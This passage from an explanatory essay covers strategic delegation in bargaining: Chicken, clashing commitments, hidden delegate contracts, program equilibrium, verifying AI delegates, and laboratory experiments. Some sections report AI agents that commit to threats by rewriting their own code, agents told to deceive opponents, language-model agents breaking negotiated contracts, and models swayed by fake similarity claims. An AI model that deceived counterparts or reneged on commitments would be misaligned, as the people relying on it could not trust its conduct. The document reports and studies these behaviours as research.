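The second owner will want a manager like that too. When both owners choose the best fraction in response to each other, each manager counts 40 per cent of the costs. Each mill produces 12 and earns 72, compared with 100 if both had kept faithful managers. Neither owner gains by switching back alone, because a mill that did so would earn 64. *Delegated bargaining and competition* (Gabrielsen and Roth, 2004) credits the economist John Vickers with showing that firms can end up in a prisoners' dilemma of this kind.

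If the firms compete by setting prices, both can gain from delegating. Gabrielsen and Roth describe manufacturers that sell through dealers and charge them more than the goods cost to make. The dealers then raise their prices, which encourages rival dealers to do the same. Customers pay more, and the manufacturers can collect the extra profit through fixed fees. In the output example, by contrast, each owner wants its own mill's aggression to make the other mill retreat.

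Mutual delegation can also harm both sides in negotiations over the environment. Lamprecht and Thum summarise a model by Segendorff in which two countries appoint negotiators who care less about the environment than they do. At least one country ends up worse off than if it had represented itself. If the negotiators also decide what to do when talks fail, both countries may do worse than without negotiation. In a related model by Buchholz, Haupt and Peters, voters elect the negotiators. When each country benefits fully from the other's efforts, voters choose governments that place no value on the environment and have nothing to gain from a deal.

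### Delegates in a game of Chicken

The danger is greatest when standing firm benefits a side only if the other side gives way. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each chooses either to dare, by driving straight on, or to swerve. In a negotiation, daring means insisting on a large demand. The first number in each cell is side 1's payoff.

| | Side 2 dares | Side 2 swerves |
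|---|---|---|
| Side 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Side 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Suppose two faithful delegates meet, and neither can predict what the other will do. In the mixed equilibrium, each dares with a probability p that makes the other indifferent between its options:

5(1 − p) − 9p = 3(1 − p) + p.

This gives p = 1/6. Each principal expects about 2.67, and the delegates crash once in every 36 meetings.

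Suppose one principal sends a delegate that is blind to the crash and scores daring at 5 whatever the other side does, so it always dares. A faithful delegate that knows this will swerve, because 1 is better than −9, and the blind delegate wins 5 for its principal. But if both principals send blind delegates, each principal gets −9.

A delegate that gives losses zero weight will still give way if it expects the other side to dare, because it scores a crash at 0 and swerving at 1. To be blind in this sense, and dare whatever the other side does, it has to score a crash above 1. Delegates that only ignore losses can still be disastrous. When two of them meet in the mixed equilibrium, each dares two-thirds of the time, so they crash in four meetings out of nine, and each principal's expected payoff is −2.33.

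Choosing between a faithful delegate and a blind one gives the principals a game of their own.

| | Side 2 sends a blind delegate | Side 2 sends a faithful delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 sends a blind delegate | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Side 1 sends a faithful delegate | 1, 5 | 2.67, 2.67 |

The choice between a faithful and a blind delegate is also a game of Chicken, because each principal does best by sending the type the other did not. If the principals choose at the same time, then in the mixed equilibrium each sends a blind delegate about 19 per cent of the time. The chance of a crash rises from 2.8 to 5.4 per cent, and each principal's expected payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.35. The option of sending a blind delegate therefore leaves both principals worse off on average, even though either would gain by being the only one to use it.

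### Commitments that clash

If one principal can visibly send a blind delegate first, the other should send a faithful one and accept 1, so both have a reason to hurry. Schelling imagined a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer binding. The first person to make such an offer wins, because the other can only take it or go without a deal. But if the two bargain by letter and an offer binds its writer from the moment of signing, both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Someone who cannot receive letters has an advantage, because they can't be deterred by news of the other side's commitment.

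Committing in an agreed order would prevent the clash. *Bargaining with commitments* (Vidal-Puga, 2003) studies a procedure in which players commit one at a time, in random order, after seeing any earlier commitments. When two players divide 100, whoever goes first takes everything, so each expects 50 before the order is drawn, and they always reach a deal. But rival firms or states may have nobody to enforce such an order.

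Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first formal model of these clashes. Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011) presents a slightly simplified version. Two sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each side privately learns whether backing down would cost it either nothing or more than the whole pie. Each side has probability q of facing the high cost, independently of the other. A delegate whose instructions may or may not be binding is in much the same position.

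Suppose the pie is 100 and q is 0.3. Each side backs down when doing so costs nothing, and if both back down, each takes what the other offered and half of anything left over. Two demands of 50 would give each side 50 for certain. Now one side demands 65 instead:

| What the sides learn | Probability | Payoff to the side demanding 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Only it is stuck | 21% | 65 |
| Only the other side is stuck | 21% | 50 |
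| Neither is stuck | 49% | 57.5 |
| Both are stuck | 9% | 0 |

On average it gets 52.3, so the larger demand is worth the risk. The other side can reason the same way. If both demand 65, each gets 45.5 on average, because they lose the whole pie 9 per cent of the time. A side that went back to demanding 50 while the other stayed at 65 would average only 38.7. Crawford showed that when high costs are fairly unlikely, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement. In Dutta's version this holds whenever q is below one half, and for any q between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the probability of disagreement is q².

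### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the same incentive in advanced AI systems that choose actions only for their expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and it will give in to credible threats itself. It therefore benefits from committing before it learns of anyone else's commitments. Kokotajlo compares this to throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken. The race to commit also discourages thinking, because an agent that takes longer to understand the situation may learn of a rival's commitment before making its own.

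In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems commit early to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gotten. When they meet, their commitments force them into a war.

The disagreement behind such a war could be small. In the earlier example with a risk-averse principal, Nash's rule gives her 33.3 and the counterpart 66.7, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her 38.2. If each side insists on the rule that favours it and considers itself reasonable, their demands add up to 104.9. They could lose the whole 100 over a difference of 4.9.

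Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent system might fail to foresee this and make a better commitment, because the race pushes systems to commit before they have thought enough to find one. He answers the objection that ruinous threats are rare among people by arguing that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI could do so by changing its own code. He presents these arguments tentatively and says he is not certain that this is a big problem. His argument also depends on others being able to learn of the new commitment and believe it, but an AI can change its code without anyone outside knowing.

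*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an AI can escape a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed solution could stop a slight overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

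### Leaving room to back down

Making commitments less certain does not necessarily reduce the danger. Dutta's 2011 paper discusses a model by Ellingsen and Miettinen in which each commitment holds with a fixed probability, however large the demand. Both sides end up demanding the entire pie, because a larger demand doesn't make the other side any less likely to back down.

Dutta gets a different result when the cost of backing down can also take intermediate values and both sides learn the costs almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. A greedy demand is then less attractive because it makes it harder for the other side to give way. Disagreement disappears if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be at least as high as under a uniform distribution. Leaders who make public promises may fit this model, because polls and rallies soon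 show how much a retreat would cost them.

In Dutta's 2023 model, where conceding carries a penalty, a moderate demand makes it less damaging for the opponent to back down. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 and the penalty is 2 per unit conceded. If both demand 60, a side that backs down keeps nothing. If its opponent demands only 45, it receives 55, loses 10 to the penalty and keeps 45. The model also allows a new round of demands after an impasse. Bargainers agree at once if they know each other well enough to abandon any plan that both would like to change. Others may start with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds, but the delay has a limit.

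The two fairness rules would be much less dangerous with penalties like these. At a penalty of 2 per unit, a side that backed down by 4.9 would lose a further 9.8. The counterpart would keep about 52 of the 66.7 he demanded, and the principal about 23.5 of her 38.2. Either would rather back down than lose the deal. A principal could build such a penalty into a delegate's score instead of forbidding it to back down. The delegate would be less likely to end up without a deal, but it would also win less against a faithful counterpart, who would know that the delegate could still back down.

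## What if the other side cannot check the delegate's instructions?

The gains from strategic delegation described so far depend on the other side knowing the delegate's instructions and trusting that they won't change. But firms rarely show these instructions to the other side and can usually change them with a phone call.

Suppose the mill makes a single offer, low or high, and the bakery's side accepts or refuses it. The payoffs come from *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002).

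| The mill's offer | The bakery's side accepts | The bakery's side refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Mill 5, bakery 1 | Both 0 |
| High | Mill 1, bakery 5 | Both 0 |

If the owner bargains for herself, she will accept 1 rather than get nothing, so the mill makes a low offer. If she sends a delegate with visible orders to refuse a low offer, the mill makes a high one and she gets 5.

Suppose the mill cannot see the orders. It has to base its offer on what it expects them to be, so the owner can't change the offer by changing the orders. If the mill expects the delegate to accept anything, it offers low. The owner would then lose 1 by secretly ordering a refusal, so she does better to tell the delegate to accept, as the mill expected. This is the argument that secret instructions do not commit the owner to anything.

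### Where secret instructions still work

The opposite expectation can also sustain itself. If the mill expects the delegate to refuse a low offer, it makes a high one, and the delegate accepts. Because the order to refuse never takes effect, the owner loses nothing by it and has no reason to change it, so the mill's expectation is correct.

Both outcomes were already Nash equilibria of the game without a delegate, meaning neither side could gain by changing only its own plan. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts don't change which Nash equilibrium outcomes are possible. His result requires everyone to know that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. When these conditions fail, as Katz thought they typically would, terms written only to motivate the agent or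 share risk can also commit the agent against outsiders. For example, a mill that knows brokers earn commission only above a minimum gain can expect a broker to bargain hard, even if the mill hasn't read the contract.

Katz's result implies that a side gains nothing by giving its delegate hidden instructions in a game where both sides move at once and there is only one Nash equilibrium. In the earlier example of the two mills, an owner gained when the manager counted only a quarter of the costs, because the rival owner saw this and cut output. If the rival can't see the manager's contract, the rival keeps producing 10. The manager then produces 13.75, and the owner earns about 86 instead of 100.

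When one side moves after the other, a hidden contract can matter. Koçkesen and Ok assume that only one side can hire a delegate, that the counterpart can see whether it faces a delegate but not the contract, and that nobody can rewrite the contract once play begins. If hiring is cheap enough, the principal's possible equilibrium payoffs, before the cost of hiring, are those that are at least what she would get by playing herself and that come from a Nash equilibrium in which the counterpart acts sensibly at every stage. In the bakery's game, these payoffs are 1 and 5. This is consistent with Katz's result, because the high offer was already a Nash outcome. It depended on a threat to refuse, which the owner would not have carried out herself but a delegate whose fee depends on refusing would.

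Koçkesen and Ok also give a reason to expect the high offer. A high offer is worth 1 to the mill for certain, while a low offer is worth 5 times the chance that the delegate accepts it. The mill should therefore offer high if it thinks that chance is below one in five. Hiring a delegate costs the owner something, and she could accept a low offer herself for free. If she hires anyway, the mill can infer that she has probably ordered a refusal. Under an equilibrium concept that formalises this reasoning, the owner always hires if the total cost is below 4.

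The inference requires the mill to assume that the bakery hired the delegate deliberately. Koçkesen and Ok think this is reasonable because hiring takes time and effort. The inference is weaker for AI delegates, since a bakery may use one simply because it is cheaper than a purchasing manager. The mill can then infer little about the AI's instructions from the bakery's choice to use it.

Koçkesen's *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) shows that when both sides can hire delegates under hidden contracts, any Nash outcome that gives each side more than it can guarantee itself can occur in equilibrium. In the bakery's game, the mill can guarantee itself only 0, since the bakery could refuse everything, and the bakery can guarantee itself 1 by accepting whatever comes. The high offer gives the mill 1 and the bakery 5, so this outcome can occur in equilibrium. In some games, delegates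 can reach an outcome that is better for both sides than the one their principals would have reached themselves. The theorem does not predict which of the possible outcomes will occur.

### When the owner can rewrite the contract

Suppose the mill offers only 1 anyway. The contract requires the delegate to refuse, which would leave the bakery with nothing. The owner could call the delegate, promise the same fee for accepting, and take the 1. If the mill expects this call, it will offer low even if it has read the original contract. Koçkesen and Ok agree that delegation has no commitment value if rewriting the contract is free and the principal and delegate have the same information. But the owner gains only 1 by rewriting, so the threat to refuse is still credible if a new contract would cost her more than that.

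Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. If the rival enters, the contract commits the firm to producing more than it would otherwise want to, but the firm and workers can then renegotiate. If they have the same information, they will agree to cut output, so the contract does not deter the rival. If one of them has private information, high output can persist, because the terms for cutting it might give the informed side a reason to misreport what it knows.

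In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) let principals announce contracts publicly and then rewrite them in secret. Their agents have private information and act simultaneously. The announcements can still have a commitment effect, depending on how each agent's best action responds to the other's and on whether the other side's actions help or hurt the principal.

*Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) models a seller whose intermediary can interrupt talks with a buyer to renegotiate the intermediary's own contract. Because renegotiation takes time, the original contract still provides some commitment, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough.

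The owner's ignorance can also protect a commitment. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, analyse a game with the same structure as the bakery's under several kinds of contract. With the bakery's payoffs, the results are:

| The delegate's contract | The mill's offer in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Visible and fixed | High |
| Hidden and fixed | Low or high |
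| Free to rewrite, and the owner sees the mill's offer | Low |
| Free to rewrite, but the owner sees only the delegate's answer | High is possible |

For the last case, suppose the delegate keeps whatever the mill pays, but owes the owner 5 if it accepts an offer and 0.5 if it refuses. The delegate accepts a high offer, because ending up with 0 is better than losing 0.5. It refuses a low offer, because accepting would lose it 4. It would then like new terms, but it would pay the owner at most 1.5 for permission to accept. The owner can't see the mill's offer, so she may suspect that it was high and that the delegate wants to keep the difference. If she holds out for her 5, the threat to refuse remains credible. In another of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, this doesn't work, because the delegate can always propose new terms that the principal will want to accept, whatever the other side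 has done.

*Commitments with Third Parties* gives a more general condition. A principal can gain from an irrevocable, visible contract only if she can stop communicating with her agent or cut her agent off from the opponent. If all three can keep talking, she can never do better than she would have done alone. Schelling's distant messenger meets the condition because new orders could not arrive in time.

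The owner of an AI delegate can easily edit its prompt during a negotiation, and she can usually read every offer it receives. This is close to the case in the table where the mill makes a low offer. A delegate can also invent a limit, such as having no authority to accept less than 5, so the mill has little reason to believe such a claim without proof. But the owner can show the mill a program's code, which she can't do with a human delegate's intentions.

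### Programs that read each other

In *Program equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which players submit programs to act for them. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with their own code. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011) credit Howard with introducing the idea in 1988.

In the earlier output example, the two mills earn 112.5 each if both produce 7.5 and 100 each if both produce 10. Suppose these are their only choices. If just one mill produces 10, it earns 125 and the other about 94, so producing 10 is better whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now let each owner submit this program:

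*If the other program is identical to this one, produce 7.5. Otherwise, produce 10.*

If both owners submit copies of the program, each copy detects the match and each mill earns 112.5. If one owner submits anything else, the other owner's mill produces 10, and the owner who switched earns at most 100. Neither owner gains by switching, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

The general result is a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) says that programs like these can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself, even in a game played only once. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats delegates with irreversible instructions as one of several kinds of commitment device. In 2010, Kalai and colleagues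 proved a similar result, the commitment folk theorem, for two players whose commitments can depend on each other. The players don't need computers, and each can choose not to commit.

The theorem does not determine which outcome the players will reach, because visible code can make either side's position believable. If the bakery submits a visible program that refuses low offers, the mill should offer high, but if the mill submits a visible program that never offers high, the bakery should accept low.

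Exact matching is also fragile. If one programmer adds a comment to an otherwise identical file, the programs no longer match and both mills produce 10. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. If both players submit this program, each simulation can start another, but eventually one simulated program cooperates by chance and all the programs before it copy that choice. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

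### Proving which program is running

A mill that receives a file doesn't know whether that file will do the bargaining. One solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that can issue cryptographic evidence of the code it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains that this can show someone who can't inspect the machine that a program is running as expected. They still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, as *FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out. A signed receipt from the company running the model is weaker evidence, because that company might be the one cheating.

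A zero-knowledge proof would let the mill check a computation without seeing its private contents. But with the most efficient earlier system that *FlashProve-Next* considers, producing a proof took 71 to 93 times as long as the model took to process its input. That system also proved the result for a simplified numerical version of the model, which can differ from the one actually running. Trusted hardware is closer to ordinary use. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon already rent it out, though not through their standard services for running AI models. It estimates that companies could adapt the hardware within two or three years if a regulator required it.

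The bakery may also want to keep its code secret, since the code could reveal the most it would pay. But then the hardware can prove only that some unknown program ran correctly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a solution in which an auditor reads the code and certifies a property of it, such as refusing low offers. The hardware then confirms that the running code has the same digital fingerprint as the code the auditor read.

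Knowing the code may still not be enough. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) notes that a verified agent can silently acquire new tools. If the bakery's delegate gained a way to ask the owner for permission to accept, a guarantee based on its original tools would no longer offer much assurance.

Language models are also hard to check because their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as instructions. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares the problem to predicting an animal's behaviour from its nervous system. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't explain most of its behaviour. Even if the other side can verify which model is running and with what prompt, it can't be sure the model will follow the prompt. In tests reported in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026),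 language-model agents negotiated contracts and then broke them when it was convenient.

Software that the other side can read can restrict what an opaque model does. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system that blocks any action an agent attempts through its tools unless the action comes with a valid proof that it complies with a signed contract. The system's guarantees don't depend on assumptions about the agent, so the mill wouldn't need to understand the model. For the bakery, a simple version would be a few lines of code that stop the model from accepting a low offer.

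Even so, the owner could email the mill and accept the low offer herself. The mill therefore needs evidence both of what the program will do and that she can't replace or bypass it. The bakery could give the delegate sole authority to sign until a deadline, but the mill would have to believe that the owner couldn't revoke that authority. If she could, she could undo the commitment, as she could with a human delegate by rewriting the contract.

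### Language models with visible programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand code for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They gave the models 239 strategies written by people and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent. The models had more trouble with programs that made random choices.

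Programs may be able to cooperate without reading each other perfectly. Suppose each mill's program produces 7.5 if it judges that the other will do the same, and each judgement is correct with probability a. An owner considering whether to produce 7.5 or 10 expects

7.5: 112.5a + 93.75(1 − a)

10: 100a + 125(1 − a).

Producing 7.5 is better if a is above about 71 per cent. At 88 per cent, it earns about 110 on average, while producing 10 earns 103. But the strategies in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's test were not written to fool the model reading them, so a rival's program might be harder to judge.

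In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. After each of ten matches, the agents could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints often, but they didn't substantially outscore their opponents. The agents' programs read the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when the agents could respond to past play instead. Each match lasted ten rounds, so some of the cooperation may have come from repetition rather than from the agents' access to each other's code.

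Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive types could persist. In a game where agents collect coins on a grid, those that simply maximised their score took over the population.

These experiments suggest that a language model can write a short program to bargain in its place, and that the other side can read that program. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), independent readers used plain-language descriptions of 100 programs written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict the programs' moves, and were right in all 755 situations sampled.

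Models also respond to information much weaker than source code. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models, before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, how similar their opponent was to them. Without this information, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of them never cooperated at 0 per cent similarity, but reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70 per cent of its decisions when similarity was 80 per cent, but it stopped cooperating at the highest levels of similarity.

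The models often reasoned that a similar opponent would probably make the same choice, so cooperating served their own interest. But Kundu and colleagues found that the Gemini and Claude models they tested responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. A dishonest counterpart might therefore get a delegate to cooperate just by claiming to be similar. The researchers collected only ten responses per decision, so small differences between models may not mean much.

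### Committing before the other side's program is known

Even if both sides can eventually prove which programs they are using, each may have to choose its program before it knows the other's. DiGiovanni's 2026 post for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, divides bargaining into two phases. The first ends when each agent knows which program the other has committed to. In the second, the programs exchange demands and plans for what to do if there is no deal. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource they are bargaining over. If not, each follows its plan, which could mean walking away or starting a conflict.

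In the first phase, agents can commit gradually. An agent might rule out accepting less than half, or hand later decisions to a successor with particular goals, and leave the rest of its program open. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit. One program in DiGiovanni's example demands everything if it can prove that the other side will eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half.

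Agents can also choose whether to learn about each other's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects that learning of it will influence her. She can try to prevent this by making herself unable to learn of his commitment. Bob may do the same, and then both could commit to high demands without knowing about the other's.

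Two sides can make incompatible commitments even when each acts reasonably on its beliefs. Suppose the bakery and the mill are dividing 100 and get nothing without a deal. The bakery thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the mill's program will accept a demand for 70. That demand is worth 52.5 on average, so the bakery prefers it to a certain 50. If the mill believes the same about the bakery, both demand 70 and there is no deal. Game theorists usually assume that players in equilibrium have correct beliefs about each other's strategies, which would rule out both sides being this confident. DiGiovanni drops that assumption.

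The model is a framework that does not yet make predictions, and DiGiovanni leaves its main implications to later work. It covers only two agents and omits reputation, private information and the choices of the people who build the AI systems. It also assumes that every commitment is fully credible. The bakery's commitment would meet that standard only if the bakery could prove which program was running and that the owner couldn't override it.

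## What happened when people bargained through delegates?

Researchers have tested delegation by paying volunteers to bargain over small sums, sometimes on someone else's behalf or through a program they instruct. Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game. Responders in this game refuse insulting offers without any help, whereas someone who cared only about money would take any offer and would need a delegate to make a refusal credible. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports that proposers usually offer 40 to 50 per cent of the money and that responders usually reject offers of about 20 per cent. So a delegate in these experiments often replaces someone who already bargains fairly hard.

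### Human delegates

In theory, a delegate helps the responder, because a visible order to refuse low offers forces the proposer to offer more. The proposer already commits by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so should not gain from a delegate. But in an experiment reported in *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy 2001), proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to or chose to. Fershtman and Gneezy conclude that people have a reason to delegate besides commitment. Perhaps responders are less willing to refuse a low offer if someone other than the principal made it.

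Responders, however, got less when they used a delegate and the proposer couldn't observe the arrangement. Proposers expected the delegate to accept lower offers than the responder would have. Suppose a proposer is dividing 100 and thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the responder herself would accept 40 and a 50 per cent chance that she would accept 20. Offering 40 would earn him 57 on average, and offering 20 would earn him 40. If he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a delegate would accept 20, that offer would earn him 64 on average, so he makes it.

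Koçkesen and Ok argued that people would expect a delegate with a hidden contract to be tough, because paying for an optional delegate signals that it has been ordered to refuse low offers. Without such a signal, people seem to assume that a delegate is softer than its principal.

Delegates can also waste some of the gain the two sides are dividing. Face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory, but negotiations elsewhere often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, argue that the difference arises because negotiators outside the laboratory usually represent someone else. In their experiment, bargaining was substantially less efficient when agents took the place of principals.

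This result supports the prediction that delegation can destroy value, but more than one mechanism could explain it. The two sides might give their delegates clashing demands, as in Crawford's model, or the delegates' own interests might hinder agreement. According to *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, the dominant view of litigation is that lawyers prolong and escalate disputes in ways that enrich the profession but not its clients. A program earns no fees from a longer dispute, so using programs as delegates would remove the conflict of interest, though the two sides could still give them clashing demands.

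Human delegates also reinterpret their instructions. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers set a limit on what an intermediary could offer. The analysis allowed for the offers this ruled out automatically, and still showed intermediaries treating the limit much like a suggestion they were free to ignore. If the bakery's owner authorises a broker to pay up to 60, the broker may therefore take 60 as a hint about what she wants to pay.

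Principals may not choose the contracts that the theory predicts. *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000) tested this in a market with two firms. Owners could reward their managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. The theory predicts they will add the bonus, but they rarely did.

The owners had good reason to avoid sales bonuses. When only one manager had a bonus, the managers did not respond as the theory predicts. In the earlier example of the two mills, an owner gained from an aggressive manager who produced 15 because the other mill cut its output. If the other manager keeps producing 10, the aggressive manager's mill earns only 75, less than the 100 it would have earned with an ordinary contract. Managers who refuse to cut output can therefore keep owners out of the prisoner's dilemma that strategic delegation creates in theory.

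### Deciding in advance

People have to instruct a program before the bargaining starts, which can change what they choose. De Melo and colleagues ran four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first, 197 people divided 20 lottery tickets with a counterpart, either directly or by telling a program what to offer. In the second, 198 people received an offer of only 2 or 3 of the 20 tickets. Some answered it themselves, while others had already told a program how to answer every possible offer.

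Participants in both experiments also played an impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses her share but does not affect the proposer's. The figures for both experiments are averages across the two games.

In the fourth experiment, 96 people played the seller of a consignment of mobile phones and negotiated the price, warranty and financing with a tough buyer. Some trained a program by showing it how they would respond to sample offers.

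| | Acting directly | Acting through a program |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| Responders who accepted 2 or 3 tickets | 62% | 39% |
| Sellers who reached a deal | 44% | 23% |

De Melo and colleagues interpret all three differences as a greater concern for fairness. But a more generous offer leaves the bargainer with less, while a readiness to refuse can improve the bargainer's terms if the other side knows about it. The sellers who used programs were tougher, lowering their demands by an average of 80 points during the talks, compared with 266 for those who bargained directly.

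The buyer was a script that made the same sequence of offers to everyone, and its best offer was worth 140 of a possible 760 points to the seller. The experiment therefore measured how many deals the programs lost, but it could not measure whether a real buyer would have conceded more, so it is unclear whether this toughness would have benefited the sellers.

The third experiment tested why people who instruct a program accept fewer unfair offers. Some of its 300 participants wrote down their answers to every possible offer in advance but had no program to represent them. They accepted 46 per cent of the unfair offers, almost the same as the 45 per cent among people who instructed a program. Those who answered on the spot accepted 60 per cent. Deciding in advance seems to make people tougher, whether or not a program then acts for them.

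De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who have to choose a rule for every case think more broadly and fall back on social norms, such as an even split, while someone who already has an offer of three tickets may pay more attention to losing them. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), the same researchers also reported that people programmed autonomous vehicles to cooperate more than they would have as drivers, because programming made selfish short-term rewards less salient. The USC Institute for Creative Technologies gives the number of volunteers as 1,225 in *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

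Other experiments had different results. De Melo and colleagues cite work by Brandts and Charness, who found that deciding in advance made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma or in Chicken. In a negotiation game studied by Grosz and colleagues, people demanded more through programs than in person. Azaria, Richardson and Rosenfeld found that people who programmed an agent were no more or less trusting but took slightly more revenge. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that interacting with an artificial agent can change which negotiating tactics people endorse, often dramatically.

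These findings make it harder to say what a faithful delegate should do. A principal might tell her program on Monday to refuse three tickets but be willing to accept them on Tuesday. The program can either follow the instruction and refuse an offer she would now take, or accept the offer and give up the firmness she may have wanted when she wrote the instruction.

### A loss that a group can prevent

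Committing through programs can also help people avoid a shared loss. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of experimental money. Each player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 units in total, everyone kept their remaining money. Otherwise, there was a 90 per cent chance that everyone would lose it.

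Six players who each give 2 per round reach the target exactly and keep 20 each. A player who gives nothing keeps 40 if the others make up the difference, but only 4 on average if they don't. Each player would therefore like someone else to pay, but also wants the group to reach the target.

When participants played for themselves, eight of 12 groups succeeded. When they chose one of five ready-made programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups did, and when they set the program's rules themselves, seven of eight did. The programs had no money to lose, but the groups using them avoided the loss at least as often as the groups without them. We would expect this from the equivalence argument, since people chose the programs knowing that they would bear any loss themselves.

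The evidence that groups with programs did better than all-human groups is weaker. In total, 20 of the 23 groups with programs succeeded. If programs made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five (Fisher's exact test). The pandemic prevented the researchers from running more sessions, and the all-human groups came from an earlier experiment.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues think programs helped because they committed people to a plan, so nobody could give in to temptation or react to feeling betrayed. The kind of plan also matters. Of those who set their own rules, 31 per cent had their program give 2 in every round, 41 per cent had it compensate when the others gave too little, and only 8 per cent had it give nothing. In bargaining, the commitments that lead to breakdown are commitments to demand more, whereas most of these programs committed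 people to contribute.

The advantage largely disappeared in mixed groups of three people and three programs, where 11 of 16 succeeded. The researchers had taken those programs from successful groups, hoping to encourage people to cooperate. Most participants who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

### Who gets the blame

People tend to treat someone else's program less generously than a person. In the first experiment by de Melo and colleagues, proposers offered an average of 7.3 tickets to a human responder and 6.3 to a program representing a human. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* calls the general tendency to cooperate less with machines the "machine penalty". It finds that agents built on language models overcome this penalty when they act fairly, but not when they act selfishly or altruistically.

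People may also blame programs when something goes wrong. After the mixed groups' games, Fernández Domingos and colleagues asked the human players whether humans or programs had contributed more. In the groups that failed, 80 per cent said humans had, although the programs had given slightly more. Those groups included only 15 human players in total, but experiments with human delegates have also found that principals receive less blame when they act through a delegate.

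Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) studied a 12-round dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with a recipient who has no say. According to Fernández Domingos and colleagues, principals who acted through agents tended to pick those who would give the least, and recipients got less than when principals decided for themselves. A principal could keep more money by choosing a selfish agent, without personally making a selfish offer.

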